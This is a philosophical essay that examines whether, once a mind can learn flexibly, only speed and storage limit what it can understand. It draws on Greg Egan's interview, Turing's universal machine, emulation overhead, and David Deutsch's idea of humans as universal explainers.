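# Whether general intelligence leaves only speed and storage as limits on further cognitive improvement

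## The claim and the three ways to read it

The speed-and-storage claim is that once a mind can learn flexibly, only its speed and storage limit further cognitive improvement. If so, no redesign can give such a mind new kinds of understanding. A being with a billion years' head start on humanity might think faster, remember more and have its own style of thought, but a patient human could eventually understand anything it understood. People who reject the claim hold that a mind's design matters apart from its speed and storage. They think some minds could understand things that others never will, or could reach that understanding in so many fewer steps that the others have no real chance of doing the same. The dispute draws on the theory of computation, the study of learning in animals and machines, and the philosophy of mind.

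### Egan's interview answer

Greg Egan, an Australian science-fiction writer, gave a much-discussed statement of the idea in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). The philosopher Russell Blackford interviewed him in 2008 for issue 42 of the magazine *Aurealis* and posted this excerpt on his blog the next year. Blackford asked about the blows that science since Copernicus has dealt to the belief that humans are special. Egan answered that this process has a limit, and that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

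Egan based this view on an analogy with computers. A computer that can perform a fairly basic set of operations is "Turing complete", which means that with the right program it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. His 1988 Amiga 500, a home computer, could do anything his 2008 iMac could if he swapped floppy disks to make up for its small memory and waited out its slow processor. He allowed one exception, responding to external events in real time, because a slower machine might not respond soon enough. He suspected that "something broadly similar" holds for what a mind can understand. Another being might be quicker than us, or have more facts within easy reach, but the same general-purpose tools would underlie its thinking and ours. Billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, and we could come to grips with it given enough patience and "a very large notebook".

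Egan is right to offer this only as a suspicion, because he extends a theorem about computers to minds by analogy, and the excerpt gives no separate argument for that step. His aliens also explain their theories, and following a theory is usually easier than finding it. A species that could follow every alien lecture might never have come up with any of the theories itself. The real-time exception also covers more than it seems to, because much thinking has a deadline.

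Some readers call the idea "Egan's General Intelligence Theorem", though the interview contains no theorem about minds. Readers also find the "equal footing" assumption in Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), but the interview is better evidence of what Egan thinks because characters in a novel need not speak for their author.

### Flexible learners, and four ways in which minds differ

Here, a system with "general intelligence" is a flexible learner, able to acquire new skills and concepts in domains it was not built for. The reference article *General intelligence* illustrates this with the example of bees, which are born able to build hives, and beavers, which have an instinct for dams. A human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb of reinforcement inside it.

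One commenter under Blackford's post objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by Egan's reasoning they should be able to understand us. Egan requires abstract reasoning, though, and not just neurons. The objection does show how much his claim depends on a threshold, since the claim allows differences as deep as the one between a worm and a physicist below the threshold but no differences that deep above it. It is also unclear whether there is a single threshold. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that it is one unified capacity. If that is right, a mind could learn flexibly in some domains but not in others, and "once a mind can learn flexibly" would not pick out one moment.

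Speed is the number of elementary operations a system performs per unit of time. The same mind runs twice as fast on a processor with twice the clock rate. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* points out that human civilization gets more operations per second by making more brains.

Storage is the amount of information a system can hold, both in long-term memory and in active use. A larger working memory therefore counts as more storage, since it lets a person keep more items in mind at once. Egan's notebook clearly enlarges long-term storage, but it is less clear whether it can substitute for working memory. Harald Striepe, another commenter under Blackford's post, argued that conscious understanding requires a certain amount of simultaneous modelling, and therefore enough working memory to grasp a complex relationship as a whole. A commenter on *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*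 (2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, took the other side, arguing that anyone who can get reliably from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length line by line while holding only a few equations in memory. They may both be right, since a person can check every line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. If Striepe is right, a notebook can't fully substitute for working memory, but the speed-and-storage claim could still hold because it already counts working memory as storage.

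Content is what a mind has learned, including facts, concepts and methods, such as a proof technique from a textbook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes in his essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) what a newcomer learns from a Rubik's Cube. These lessons are also content, and they include parity and the notion of an operator, a sequence of moves that makes a limited swap and disturbs little else. Yudkowsky remarks that somebody who has already solved the Cube would find group theory easier to invent. Content can thus make further content easier to reach, with no change to the brain.

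Structure is the built-in organisation of a mind, which its own learning does not change. It includes the mind's built-in learning rule. For example, two infants might hear the same speech, but one revises a wrong guess about grammar after a single surprising sentence, while the other needs fifty. If both habits are present from birth and no amount of study changes them, the infants differ in structure, regardless of how fast their neurons fire or how much they can remember.

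### Reach, cost and practice

With these terms in hand, the speed-and-storage claim splits into three.

- Reach version: given unlimited time and storage, any flexible learner could understand whatever any other mind can.
- Cost version: it could do so at an extra cost small enough to count as a mere difference in speed or storage.
- Practical version: with the time, storage and data actually available, changes of structure make no important difference.

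Let T_A(x) be the number of elementary operations that a flexible learner A needs to understand a theory x, and T_B(x) the number that another mind B needs. The reach version requires only that T_A(x) be finite whenever T_B(x) is. One natural way to make the cost version exact is to require a moderate constant c such that T_A(x) ≤ c · T_B(x) for every x. With a processor c times as fast, A would then understand every theory at least as quickly as B. If T_A(x)/T_B(x) grows without bound as theories get harder, no fixed increase in speed will let A keep up. Storage needs a condition of the same form.

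The practical version adds a budget of operations, which are those a mind will get to perform before it dies or the question stops mattering. Every important x within B's budget must also be within A's. The budget should also include data, because a mind with unlimited time and paper may still lack the one observation that would settle a question.

Suppose a person works through an alien theory by hand, and the theory depends on recognising when two diagrams, each with twenty points joined by lines, have the same pattern of connections. The aliens have a built-in procedure that decides this in 10,000 steps. The person lacks that procedure and knows no better method than trying every way of matching one diagram's points to the other's. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, such matchings, and the person must try them all to be sure that two diagrams differ. If both work at one step or one matching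 per second, with as much paper as they want, the alien finishes in under three hours and the person in about 77 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe.

The number of matchings is finite, so the example is consistent with the reach version. The practical version fails badly, because a person born with the alien procedure would finish in an afternoon with no more speed or memory than before. The cost version also fails as long as the person is stuck with checking matchings. Adding a twenty-first point multiplies the number of matchings by twenty-one, so a few more points soon cancel any fixed gain in speed. Human mathematicians do have better ways of comparing such diagrams, but the example only requires a person who has none. That person could escape the limit by learning the alien procedure or by emulation, which means reproducing the alien's computation step by step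 and adds its own overhead.

Much of the public argument over Egan's remark sets one version of the claim against another. In the discussion of *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, one commenter imagined spending 10^100 lifetimes of the universe writing in notebooks and ending with a pile of 10^10 notebooks that "might be called an understanding". To say that he could do this "in principle", he added, "seems awfully disingenuous". His objection counts against the practical version but does not refute the reach version.

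Participants in the same discussion also asked whether people whose attention span is too short for them ever to learn quantum field theory could understand it in principle. One side answered that a limit is a limit, whatever its source. The other replied that Egan meant what people could understand given time and inclination, and asked whether we would say the same of somebody who could learn the theory but couldn't afford the textbooks. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone else can provide the money without altering how the reader's mind works. An attention span that no training will lengthen is part of the mind's built-in organisation, so it is a difference of structure on the definition above. Enough time and notes might overcome that difference, but somebody has to show that they would.

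### Fixing the boundary first

In the diagram example, a defender of the speed-and-storage claim can reply that the person merely lacked a method, that methods are content, and that a flexible learner can acquire content. That reply is reasonable here, but using it for every case would make the claim trivially true.

Another comment under *Interview with Greg Egan* compares two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, running on the same hardware. Rybka plays about 400 points better on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means it should take about ten of every eleven points in games between them. Raw speed and memory do not explain the gap, because the hardware is the same. If neither program can rewrite its own way of choosing moves, the gap is one of structure. A human player who reads about a better way of choosing moves and adopts it has gained content. So the same improvement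 can count as structure or content, depending on whether the player could have learned it.

If defenders of the claim can choose labels after seeing an improvement, no improvement can count against them. They can call a better learning rule "a method", and therefore content. If someone gets better at spotting analogies, they can call that speed, because the person reaches the same answers sooner. If every improvement can be relabelled this way, the claim is true whatever minds are like and tells us nothing about them. Opponents can also choose labels to suit their case. Learning changes the connections in a brain, so they could call every trained brain a new structure and cite any educated adult as a refutation.

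A fair test requires fixing the boundary before looking at cases, and the definitions above do this in two places. Speed is measured in operations, not answers, so finding a proof in fewer steps does not by itself make a mind faster. A trait belongs to structure if the mind's own learning cannot change it, even if its effects fade with time. For example, an infant who needs fifty examples may grow up to speak as well as one who needs a single example, but their learning rules still differ. On the practical version, the forty-nine extra examples count because a learner may never get them.

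### Who holds what, and why it matters

Egan suspects that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters for what a mind can understand. The physicist David Deutsch argues for a similar conclusion on other grounds. He calls humans "universal explainers", beings that can create any explanation that any being can create. Yudkowsky disagrees, and argues in *Complex Novelty* that some insights are out of reach without a brain of sufficient size and sufficient design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats quality superintelligence as a separate category, meaning a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter in quality. Yudkowsky's "size" may be no more than storage, which is already a limit under the speed-and-storage claim, so the disagreement is over whether some insights also depend on the brain's design.

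The answer affects, among other things, what minds of the far future could be like. If the reach version of the claim is true, a person today could in principle follow the best thinking of any later civilization from beginning to end. If it is false, each redesign of a mind might produce insights that could not have been explained to any earlier mind.

Yudkowsky came to the question through a scene in Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character named Peer has contributed new results to group theory, written over three hundred comic operas and studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. He now contentedly carves table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky was horrified by the scene, which he took as a picture of a mind that has used up everything better. One of his commenters read it differently, and the passage supports that reading, because software assigns Peer his vocations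 at random intervals and the table legs are therefore no sign that he has run out of mathematics. Yudkowsky also does not think that a mind of fixed design would have to run out of better things to do. He estimates, though not conclusively, that any one level of intelligence offers far more new things worth learning than a mind could learn in the time it could bear to spend at that level.

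## Universal computation: what one machine can do for another

Egan's comparison of his Amiga with his iMac rests on a theorem that Alan Turing proved before electronic computers existed. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of every machine of a certain kind when given a description of the machine to imitate. Applying the theorem to minds takes several further steps, some of which are much less secure than the theorem itself.

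### Turing's machines

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person computing a number to a very simple machine. A tape divided into squares runs through the machine, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of internal states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. A table of what it does for each combination of state and symbol describes the machine completely.

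Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with blank squares between them. It has four states. In state 1 it prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4. In state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1.

He then turned such tables into strings of letters. State 1 becomes DA, state 2 becomes DAA, and so on. A blank is D, the figure 0 is DC and the figure 1 is DCC. The first rule of the example, "in state 1 on a blank square, print 0, move right, enter state 2", becomes DADDCRDAA. A semicolon separates each rule from the next. The resulting text describes the whole machine and can be written on another machine's tape.

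The universal machine starts with such a text in front of it. After the text it keeps a running record of the machine it is imitating, in which each entry gives the contents of that machine's tape and, just before the scanned symbol, a code for its state. To imitate one step, the universal machine goes through this cycle:

1. It finds the latest entry in the record and marks the imitated machine's state and scanned symbol.
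2. It goes through the rules one at a time, comparing the state and symbol at the head of each rule with the pair it has marked, until they match.
3. It marks the rest of the matching rule, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter.
4. If the rule prints a 0 or a 1, it prints that figure at the end of its own tape as output.
5. It writes a new entry in the record with the rule's changes made, erases its marks and begins again.

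For the alternating machine, the first entry is state 1 on a blank tape. The universal machine finds DADDCRDAA, prints 0, and writes an entry with a 0 on the first square and the machine in state 2 on the second.

The universal machine's own table never changes, but it can imitate a machine with a million states because the extra complexity is stored on the tape. Turing also proved that no machine of this kind can correctly tell from every possible description whether the machine described will print figures for ever. This limit applies to the universal machine and to everything it can imitate, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others.

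### The theorem and the thesis

The theorem covers only Turing machines. Extending it to calculation in general requires the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as one that has a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, without needing insight or ingenuity.

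Turing did not think he had proved this, and he called all the arguments for it "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The best evidence is that Church and several others defined calculation in very different ways, and all their definitions pick out the same functions. Some logicians think a proof is possible. Saul Kripke, for instance, treated a computation as a kind of deduction and derived the thesis from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. His derivation also assumes that a standard logical language can express the steps of any mathematical argument, which Turing might have considered another appeal to intuition.

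The Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can compute by rote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Turing nor Church proved that a Turing machine can simulate anything science can describe, including brains, though writers on the mind often read the thesis that way. There are exactly defined mathematical functions that no Turing machine can compute, and it is an open question whether a complete neuroscience will need any of them. In 1985, David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. That principle would cover brains, but it is a claim about physics and needs its own support.

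### From machines to minds

Spelled out, the argument from universal computation to the reach version runs like this:

1. Every mind is a computation that some Turing machine could perform.
2. A human with a notebook is a universal computer.
3. A universal computer can emulate any computation that a Turing machine can perform.
4. So a human with a notebook can emulate any mind.

Premise 3 is Turing's theorem. Premise 2 needs only the converse of the Church–Turing thesis, that a person can do by hand whatever a Turing machine does. This is easy to establish because the machine's table is already a list of instructions that a person can follow. Premise 1 requires more than the thesis, because an effective method by definition involves no insight, and nobody has shown that all thinking can be reduced to such methods.

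Premise 1 would fail for an accelerating Turing machine, a hypothetical device that performs each step in half the time of the step before. If the first step takes one second, the machine completes infinitely many steps within two seconds, so it can determine whether any given ordinary Turing machine ever halts. Nobody knows whether physics permits such a machine. If an alien brain contained a process like this, a human could not emulate it, even with unlimited paper. Premise 1 is still a reasonable working assumption, because no known feat of human or animal thought requires such a process.

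Finite memory does not count against premise 2, because the reach version grants unlimited storage. A brain on its own can hold only so much, so it is not a universal computer, but neither is any real machine on its own. Turing remarked in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine". The paper supplies the memory that the brain lacks, and the brain has very little left to do. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols. To run it, a person has to remember which of the seven states comes next and consult a table of 28 entries.

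Copying errors do more damage, but repeating each step can correct them. If a careful clerk makes one slip in every 10,000 steps, a computation of 10^15 steps will contain about 10^11 slips, and any one of them might ruin everything after it. The clerk can instead perform each step nine times and accept the majority result, which can be wrong only if at least five of the nine attempts go wrong. If slips are independent and the clerk counts the votes correctly, the chance that any error survives the whole computation is about one in 800. This takes nine times as much work, and it does not help if the clerk has misread a rule and makes the same mistake each time.

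The argument also assumes that someone supplies the program, because a universal machine can't imitate another machine until it has a description of that machine on its tape. Turing showed how to turn each description into a whole number, so a person could in principle list every program, including the alien's. But the theorem doesn't help a species find the right program on that list by itself. There are about 2.6 × 10^120 different strings of just 400 bits, and Turing's limit rules out any general test that would separate the programs that keep producing output from the ones that stall.

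Universal computation implies only that a human can emulate any mind whose program they have. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who writes a 400-bit program that unfolds into a simulated universe containing an enormously advanced civilization. The programmer can run the program and question the civilization. Yudkowsky thinks it would still be worth distinguishing the programmer's mind from the civilization's, which seems right. The same distinction applies between a clerk and an alien mind whose program the clerk has on paper, whether or not the clerk comes to understand what the alien understands.

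### Thirty-two million years of clerical work

A processor that performs a billion steps a second finishes a computation of 10^15 steps in under twelve days. A person working by hand at one step a second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years. If clerks did the work at the same speed, eight hours a day for forty years each, it would take about 2.4 million careers.

The work can continue after a clerk dies. The contents of the tape, the position of the scanned square and the current state determine everything that follows, so a successor needs only the notebooks and a note of where to resume. But a long chain of clerks is then emulating the other mind, and each sees at most a tiny part of the computation. If the emulated mind performs 10^15 operations a second, the 2.4 million careers produce one second of its thought.

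The notebook can be very large. A page ruled in five-millimetre squares holds about 2,500 symbols, so a 200-page notebook holds half a million. If every step fills a new square, 10^15 steps fill two billion notebooks. If each notebook is a centimetre thick, the stack is 20,000 kilometres high, more than one and a half times the Earth's diameter.

A clerk who can erase needs less paper. Adleman and Loui's *Space-Bounded Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* gives a new proof that a Turing machine can redo any computation of T steps in storage of order T/log T. Leaving constants aside, that reduces the pile to about 40 million notebooks, but the clerk must spend extra time recomputing what has been erased. Many computations use far less storage than this. A program that never uses more than eight gigabytes of memory, however long it runs, would fit in about 128,000 notebooks with one bit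 to a square, which is a large library but smaller than some that exist. The clerk would run out of time on such programs long before running out of paper.

### Overhead

All these figures assume that one step by hand reproduces one step of the original, but emulation usually takes more. Turing's universal machine searches through its rules and writes out a complete new entry for every step it imitates, which is very slow.

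In *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966), Hennie and Stearns gave a much faster method for simulating machines with several tapes, each with its own reading head. A simulator that stores all those tapes on a single tape may have to run back and forth between the heads' positions, so simulating T steps can take about T^2 steps. Hennie and Stearns instead kept the symbols under all the heads together in one "home" column and moved the stored contents past it. Because moving everything at every step would be just as slow, they divided the storage on each side of home into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and left room in the blocks for overflow, so most steps disturb only the blocks nearest home.

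A rearrangement that reaches as far as block i takes at most β · 2^i operations, where β is a constant. Over n steps of the imitated machine, rearrangements of that size happen at most n/2^(i−2) times, so together they take at most 4βn operations. This bound doesn't depend on i, because longer rearrangements are proportionally rarer. There are only about log₂ n + 2 sizes, so the total for one tape is at most 4βn(log₂ n + 2) operations, which is of order n log n. Multiplying by the number of tapes changes only the constant.

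A universal machine can use the same method. *Tópicos em Complexidade Computacional* (da Silva, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives a version that imitates T steps of any machine in at most C · T log T steps. The constant C depends on the imitated machine's alphabet and its number of tapes and states, but not on the length of the input. For 10^15 steps, log₂ T is about 50, so even if C were 1, the clerk's 32 million years would become 1.6 billion. On one tape, the T^2 method would take 10^30 steps, or about 3 × 10^22 years.

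This overhead is modest between similar computers. The logarithm grows slowly, doubling from 50 to 100 when the computation grows from 10^15 steps to 10^30. C stays small when each basic operation of one machine translates into a few operations of the other, as with an Amiga and an iMac. For example, *Computational Complexity*, a textbook draft (Arora and Barak, 2007), shows that a machine restricted to 0, 1 and two special markers can simulate one with a 32-symbol alphabet in at most twenty times as many steps.

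Emulation also lets someone with a slow method use a faster one. If the aliens in the earlier diagram example write down their 10,000-step procedure, and C is 100, the person can emulate it in about 13 million steps. At one step a second, that takes five months instead of 77 billion years.

This is not enough for the cost version, which requires one moderate constant that covers every theory. The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, and C, though fixed for any one machine, has no upper limit across machines. A clerk who looks up rules by searching a list might need a billion comparisons to simulate each step of a mind with a billion rules.

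A small change of structure can provably beat any fixed increase in speed. Arora and Barak give the example of checking whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards. A machine with a separate work tape copies the string onto it, then compares the two copies by running one head forwards and the other backwards, and finishes in fewer than 3n steps. A machine with a single tape needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n^2, whatever its program. Doubling the length of the string roughly doubles the work for the first machine and quadruples it for the second, so the single-tape machine takes longer on long enough strings even if its steps are faster by any fixed factor. The extra tape adds a second place to read from but no storage, since the single tape was already unlimited. Neither speed nor storage therefore accounts for the difference, although complexity theorists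 often treat a gap of this size as minor, and a person with two notebooks does not have the single-tape machine's handicap.

Quantum computers might open a much wider gap. Arora and Barak name them as the one possible exception to the rule that Turing machines can simulate every physically realizable computer with little loss of efficiency. In 2007 they added that nobody knew whether such computers were physically possible, but engineers have since built them. Describing the state of n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, generally takes 2^n numbers. An ordinary computer can calculate those numbers to any precision, so a quantum computer can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. But fifty qubits take about 10^15 numbers, and in the most direct method a single quantum operation may change them all, which would take the clerk another 32 million years. Some quantum computations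 can be simulated faster, and nobody has proved that the rest can't be. If some minds relied on quantum computation, the reach version would still hold, but the cost version might not.

### The ant with a large notebook

Even a very simple machine can be universal, as Minsky's seven-state machine shows. One reader of Egan's interview inferred from this that anyone who calls a human mind Turing complete should say the same of an ant's. With enough patience and a large enough surface to mark with pheromones, the chemicals ants use to lay trails, the ant would seem to stand in the same relation to us as Egan's patient human does to the aliens. Yet few people would expect the ant to understand what we had to tell it.

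The natural reply is that ants cannot learn and follow arbitrary rules. In a 1950 passage that Arora and Barak quote, Turing described a human computer as working from a book of rules that changes whenever he starts a new job. Nobody can give an ant a new book of rules. It reacts to marks on the ground in a limited number of ways, and nothing suggests that those reactions together form a universal machine.

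That is probably right about real ants, but a universal machine doesn't learn rules either. Its table is fixed, and it receives new instructions only as marks on the tape. An insect whose inborn reactions matched Minsky's 28 entries would be a universal computer, given unlimited ground to mark, even if it never learned anything. If minds are computations, somebody could encode a physicist's mind in pheromones and the insect would emulate the physicist, but hardly anyone would conclude that the insect had mastered abstract reasoning.

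A defender who answers the ant objection by appealing to learning is therefore no longer using universality as the test of a mind. The ability to learn new rules and see what they are for may well put humans past some threshold, but Turing's theorem is not evidence that it does. Turing described the work that his planned electronic computer would take over as clerical labour done to fixed rules "and without understanding", and a person with a notebook needs only the ability to do such work to be a universal computer.

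## Universal explanation and the threshold of general intelligence

David Deutsch holds that people's brains are universal computers and their minds are universal explainers, able to create any explanation that any being can create. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he comes very close to the speed-and-storage claim, writing that there can be no superhuman mind as such, only automation that lets the existing kind of human thinking run faster and with more working memory. He also writes that artificial scientists and philosophers will never use concepts that humans are inherently unable to understand, and that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense".

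Most of this matches the reach version, but some of it goes further. The reach version requires only that humans could understand what other minds understand, whereas a universal explainer could also have thought of it. The phrase "in every important sense" also seems to imply the practical version. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in the comments under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, replied jokingly that by this reasoning he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, because he is a universal explainer too. Most people would consider losing every game an important difference, so his reply counts against the practical version. It does not count against the reach version, because Häggström could still go through the game afterwards and work out why he lost.

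### Hardware, love and mathematical insight

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, a podcast from January 2022, Deutsch divides his argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he starts from the fact that brains are Turing complete, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run. He accepts that these limits would stop people from solving many instances of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe. But he holds that all our hardware limitations "boil down to speed and memory capacity", and that people can add as much of either as any other being has.

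The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested a different kind of limit. Apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, and aliens might comprehend something we cannot because their brains have parts adapted to it. Some people similarly think that a machine could never feel love because it lacks the right biological parts. Deutsch answers both suggestions with one argument:

1. Suppose that some part of the brain produces love, or mathematical insight, and that somebody is born without it.
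2. That part is connected to the rest of the brain in the usual way, through electrical signals and changes in the concentration of chemicals.
3. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust.
4. The device would do the same job as the missing part, so a person who had it installed could feel love or have the insight.

The last step is controversial when applied to feelings. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that if chips replaced every neuron in a brain, the body might keep behaving normally while nobody felt anything. Deutsch replied that this would require something in the brain besides computation, which he regards as dualism. This dispute mostly doesn't affect mathematical insight, where what matters is whether the person comes up with the right ideas.

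Even so, the argument proves less than Deutsch needs. The person in the example gained mathematical insight from a device that changed the person's structure, not from more speed or memory. At most, Deutsch has shown that engineers could repair any such gap once they knew what the missing part computed.

The person could not replace the device by calculating its signals by hand, as a defender might propose, because a signal written in a notebook does not reach the neurons that need it. When Pinker remarked that the chip in a washing machine is badly suited to playing video games, Deutsch agreed that input and output do not "universalise". Similarly, any universal computer can work out the device's signals, but something still has to deliver them inside the brain in time.

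Deutsch's distinction between hardware and software also differs from the distinction between structure and content. He told Patel that software can be genetic, meaning present from the beginning but not immutable. He also guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons to transfer the program from a human mind. On his account, then, apes mainly lack software. But no ape can acquire that software by learning, so by the definitions used here the ape lacks structure. Even if every limit of hardware is a limit of speed or memory, a mind could still be limited by the structure of its inborn software.

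### The jump to universality

Deutsch thinks humans got their software in a single jump. His term "jump to universality" refers to the tendency of gradually improving systems to suddenly gain a lot of functionality and become universal in some domain. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of reader's notes on the book, collects several of his examples. A scribe who writes in pictograms can keep adding new pictures, but some words will always lack one. An alphabet's small set of letters can spell every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet.

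Number systems made the same jump. Adding a symbol for a larger number extends a system's range, but writing numbers far beyond the highest symbol still requires repeating it as a tally. If M, for 1,000, is the highest Roman numeral, a million takes a thousand Ms. The modern system uses ten symbols and the rule that a digit's value depends on its position, so a million takes seven digits.

To prove that this rule covers every whole number, divide the number by ten and write down the remainder as the last digit. Do the same with each quotient, writing each new digit to the left of the previous one, until the quotient reaches zero. Each quotient is smaller than the one before, so the procedure always ends.

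Decimal digits are universal for whole numbers, but fractions require additional rules. Turing proved that his machine is universal for a definite kind of computation by designing it on paper. Nobody has a comparable proof for explanations. "Every explanation that any being can create" is a much vaguer domain, and no one has found a procedure that covers it. In the book, Deutsch calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that other levels of universality are conceivable and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none.

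The number example also counts against the version of the claim about resources. A shepherd who cuts one notch for each sheep can record any whole number, so tallying is already universal, and Deutsch claims only that the older systems were not universal "without tallying". Positional digits record the same numbers with fewer marks. A thousand takes a thousand notches but only four digits, a million takes a million notches but only seven digits, and the ratio grows without limit. If two systems can cover the same numbers and differ this much in the marks they need, two universal explainers might cover the same explanations and differ just as much in the resources they need.

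### From running programs to creating explanations

Explanatory universality does not follow from computational universality. A universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, while an explainer has to come up with explanations that nobody has supplied. Some of Deutsch's admirers think that one does follow from the other. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* claims that people's power to create explanatory knowledge "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis". But Deutsch himself relies on the distinction between running a program and creating knowledge when he discusses how to recognise a thinking machine. If a program makes a good joke, he asks who created the knowledge in the joke. If the programmer did, the joke is no evidence that the program thinks.

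In the dialogue with Pinker, however, Deutsch does argue that the limits of computation set a limit on all minds. In his argument, a universal Turing machine can perform any computation that any physical object can perform, so there must be a program that would make it an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He adds that no program could be more than an AGI, because no program can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine.

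If minds are computations, then such a program does exist, but the claim about the maximum needs a further premise. No chess program can exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine, yet some chess programs are far better than others. Similarly, all minds may have the same upper limit without the human mind being anywhere near it. Deutsch comes close to this point a moment later, when he tells Pinker that a universal machine would mainly lack knowledge. People can program it to speak any language, but somebody has to create the knowledge that goes into the program. His view of apes also supports this point. If an ape's brain could run a human mind and apes still explain nothing, then universal hardware is not enough to make an explainer.

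A person who wrote out every possible text would produce every explanation, but would still have to recognise the good ones, just as someone who listed every program would still have to identify the alien's. Whether humans can recognise every good explanation is the question in dispute.

### The supernatural, and the reach of explanations

Deutsch's best-known argument for the second universality is that denying it is irrational. If the aliens Rees imagines had only more speed and memory, we could catch up by using computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. If instead we were qualitatively unable to understand what they understood, part of the world would be inexplicable, and Deutsch considers that claim equivalent to appealing to the supernatural. He writes that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain need never have given up the myth of Persephone,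 the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld brings winter.

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science writer John Horgan defends Rees's view, which he considers more scientific because natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Horgan is right that a limit on brains would not be supernatural. No chimpanzee can understand quantum mechanics, yet it is physics. Likewise, if aliens could explain something that humans could not, it would still be explicable. But evolution does not prove that such a limit exists, since natural selection also produced the brains that discovered quantum mechanics, even though understanding it was no use to our ancestors.

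Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees are not explainers, so their failures are not evidence about the limits of explainers. That answer works only if there is a sharp line between explainers and other minds. The argument from the supernatural therefore depends on this line and can't establish that it exists.

Speaking with Patel, Deutsch made a more modest case. He conceded that no experiment could prove his view wrong, but argued that calling a problem insoluble is a bad explanation, because people could say the same about anything. For example, it would be hard to refute by experiment the claim that a robot with a few minutes of prepared remarks had just replaced Patel. Showing that something is impossible requires an argument for why it is impossible. Logicians have such arguments for undecidable propositions, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Deutsch added that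 even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, we could still write it down and understand its properties, though we could not always calculate its values.

This is a good reason not to give up on a problem just because someone has declared it insoluble, but it is much weaker as evidence that humans can solve every problem. Anyone who claims that human ability is unlimited has to explain why, just as anyone who claims that a problem is insoluble does.

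Deutsch also appeals to the "reach" of explanations, their power to account for things far beyond the observations that prompted them. According to *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020), he attributes reach to theories being hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would spoil the explanation. For example, the theory that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes winter in Europe also implies that it is then summer in Australia. The Persephone myth is easy to vary, since a storyteller could replace her with another goddess and account for winter just as well.

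Deutsch moves from the reach of explanations to the reach of humans, which he calls essentially the same thing. But a theory can have unlimited reach even if its inventor does not. General relativity applies across the universe, but it does not explain how children inherit eye colour, and Einstein's discovery of it is not evidence that he could have found every other theory. A species might have several theories that hold everywhere and still be unable to think of the next one.

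Deutsch gave Pinker what may be a better argument. Nobody in 1900 who wondered how to generate electricity in 2000 would have looked to the uranium atom. A machine built then that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that any thinker confined to a fixed range of ideas eventually meets a problem it cannot solve. He is probably right, but the example cannot show that humans are free of such confinement. If there were an idea that no human could think of, humans would be unable to solve problems that required it, and those problems might look to them like ordinary hard ones.

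### The cat and the door handle

Patel tested the idea of a sharp line with the example of a cat that wants to get through a closed door. The cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps on the handle, although it has never seen a cat or human open a door that way. Patel described the cat as forming a theory that turning the handle will open the door, then doing an experiment. If the cat's creativity is bounded, human creativity might be too, only with wider limits.

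Deutsch replied that the cat needs no creativity. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest avoids trees arranged in a pattern it has never seen, because its genes contain a very sophisticated program for turning what it sees into suitable behaviour. Another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. A program that lets a cat jump on a branch could just as well let it jump on a handle. When people around a campfire tell each other about a wolf that almost ate them, the task takes much less sophisticated programming, but Deutsch counts it as creative because telling a story is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

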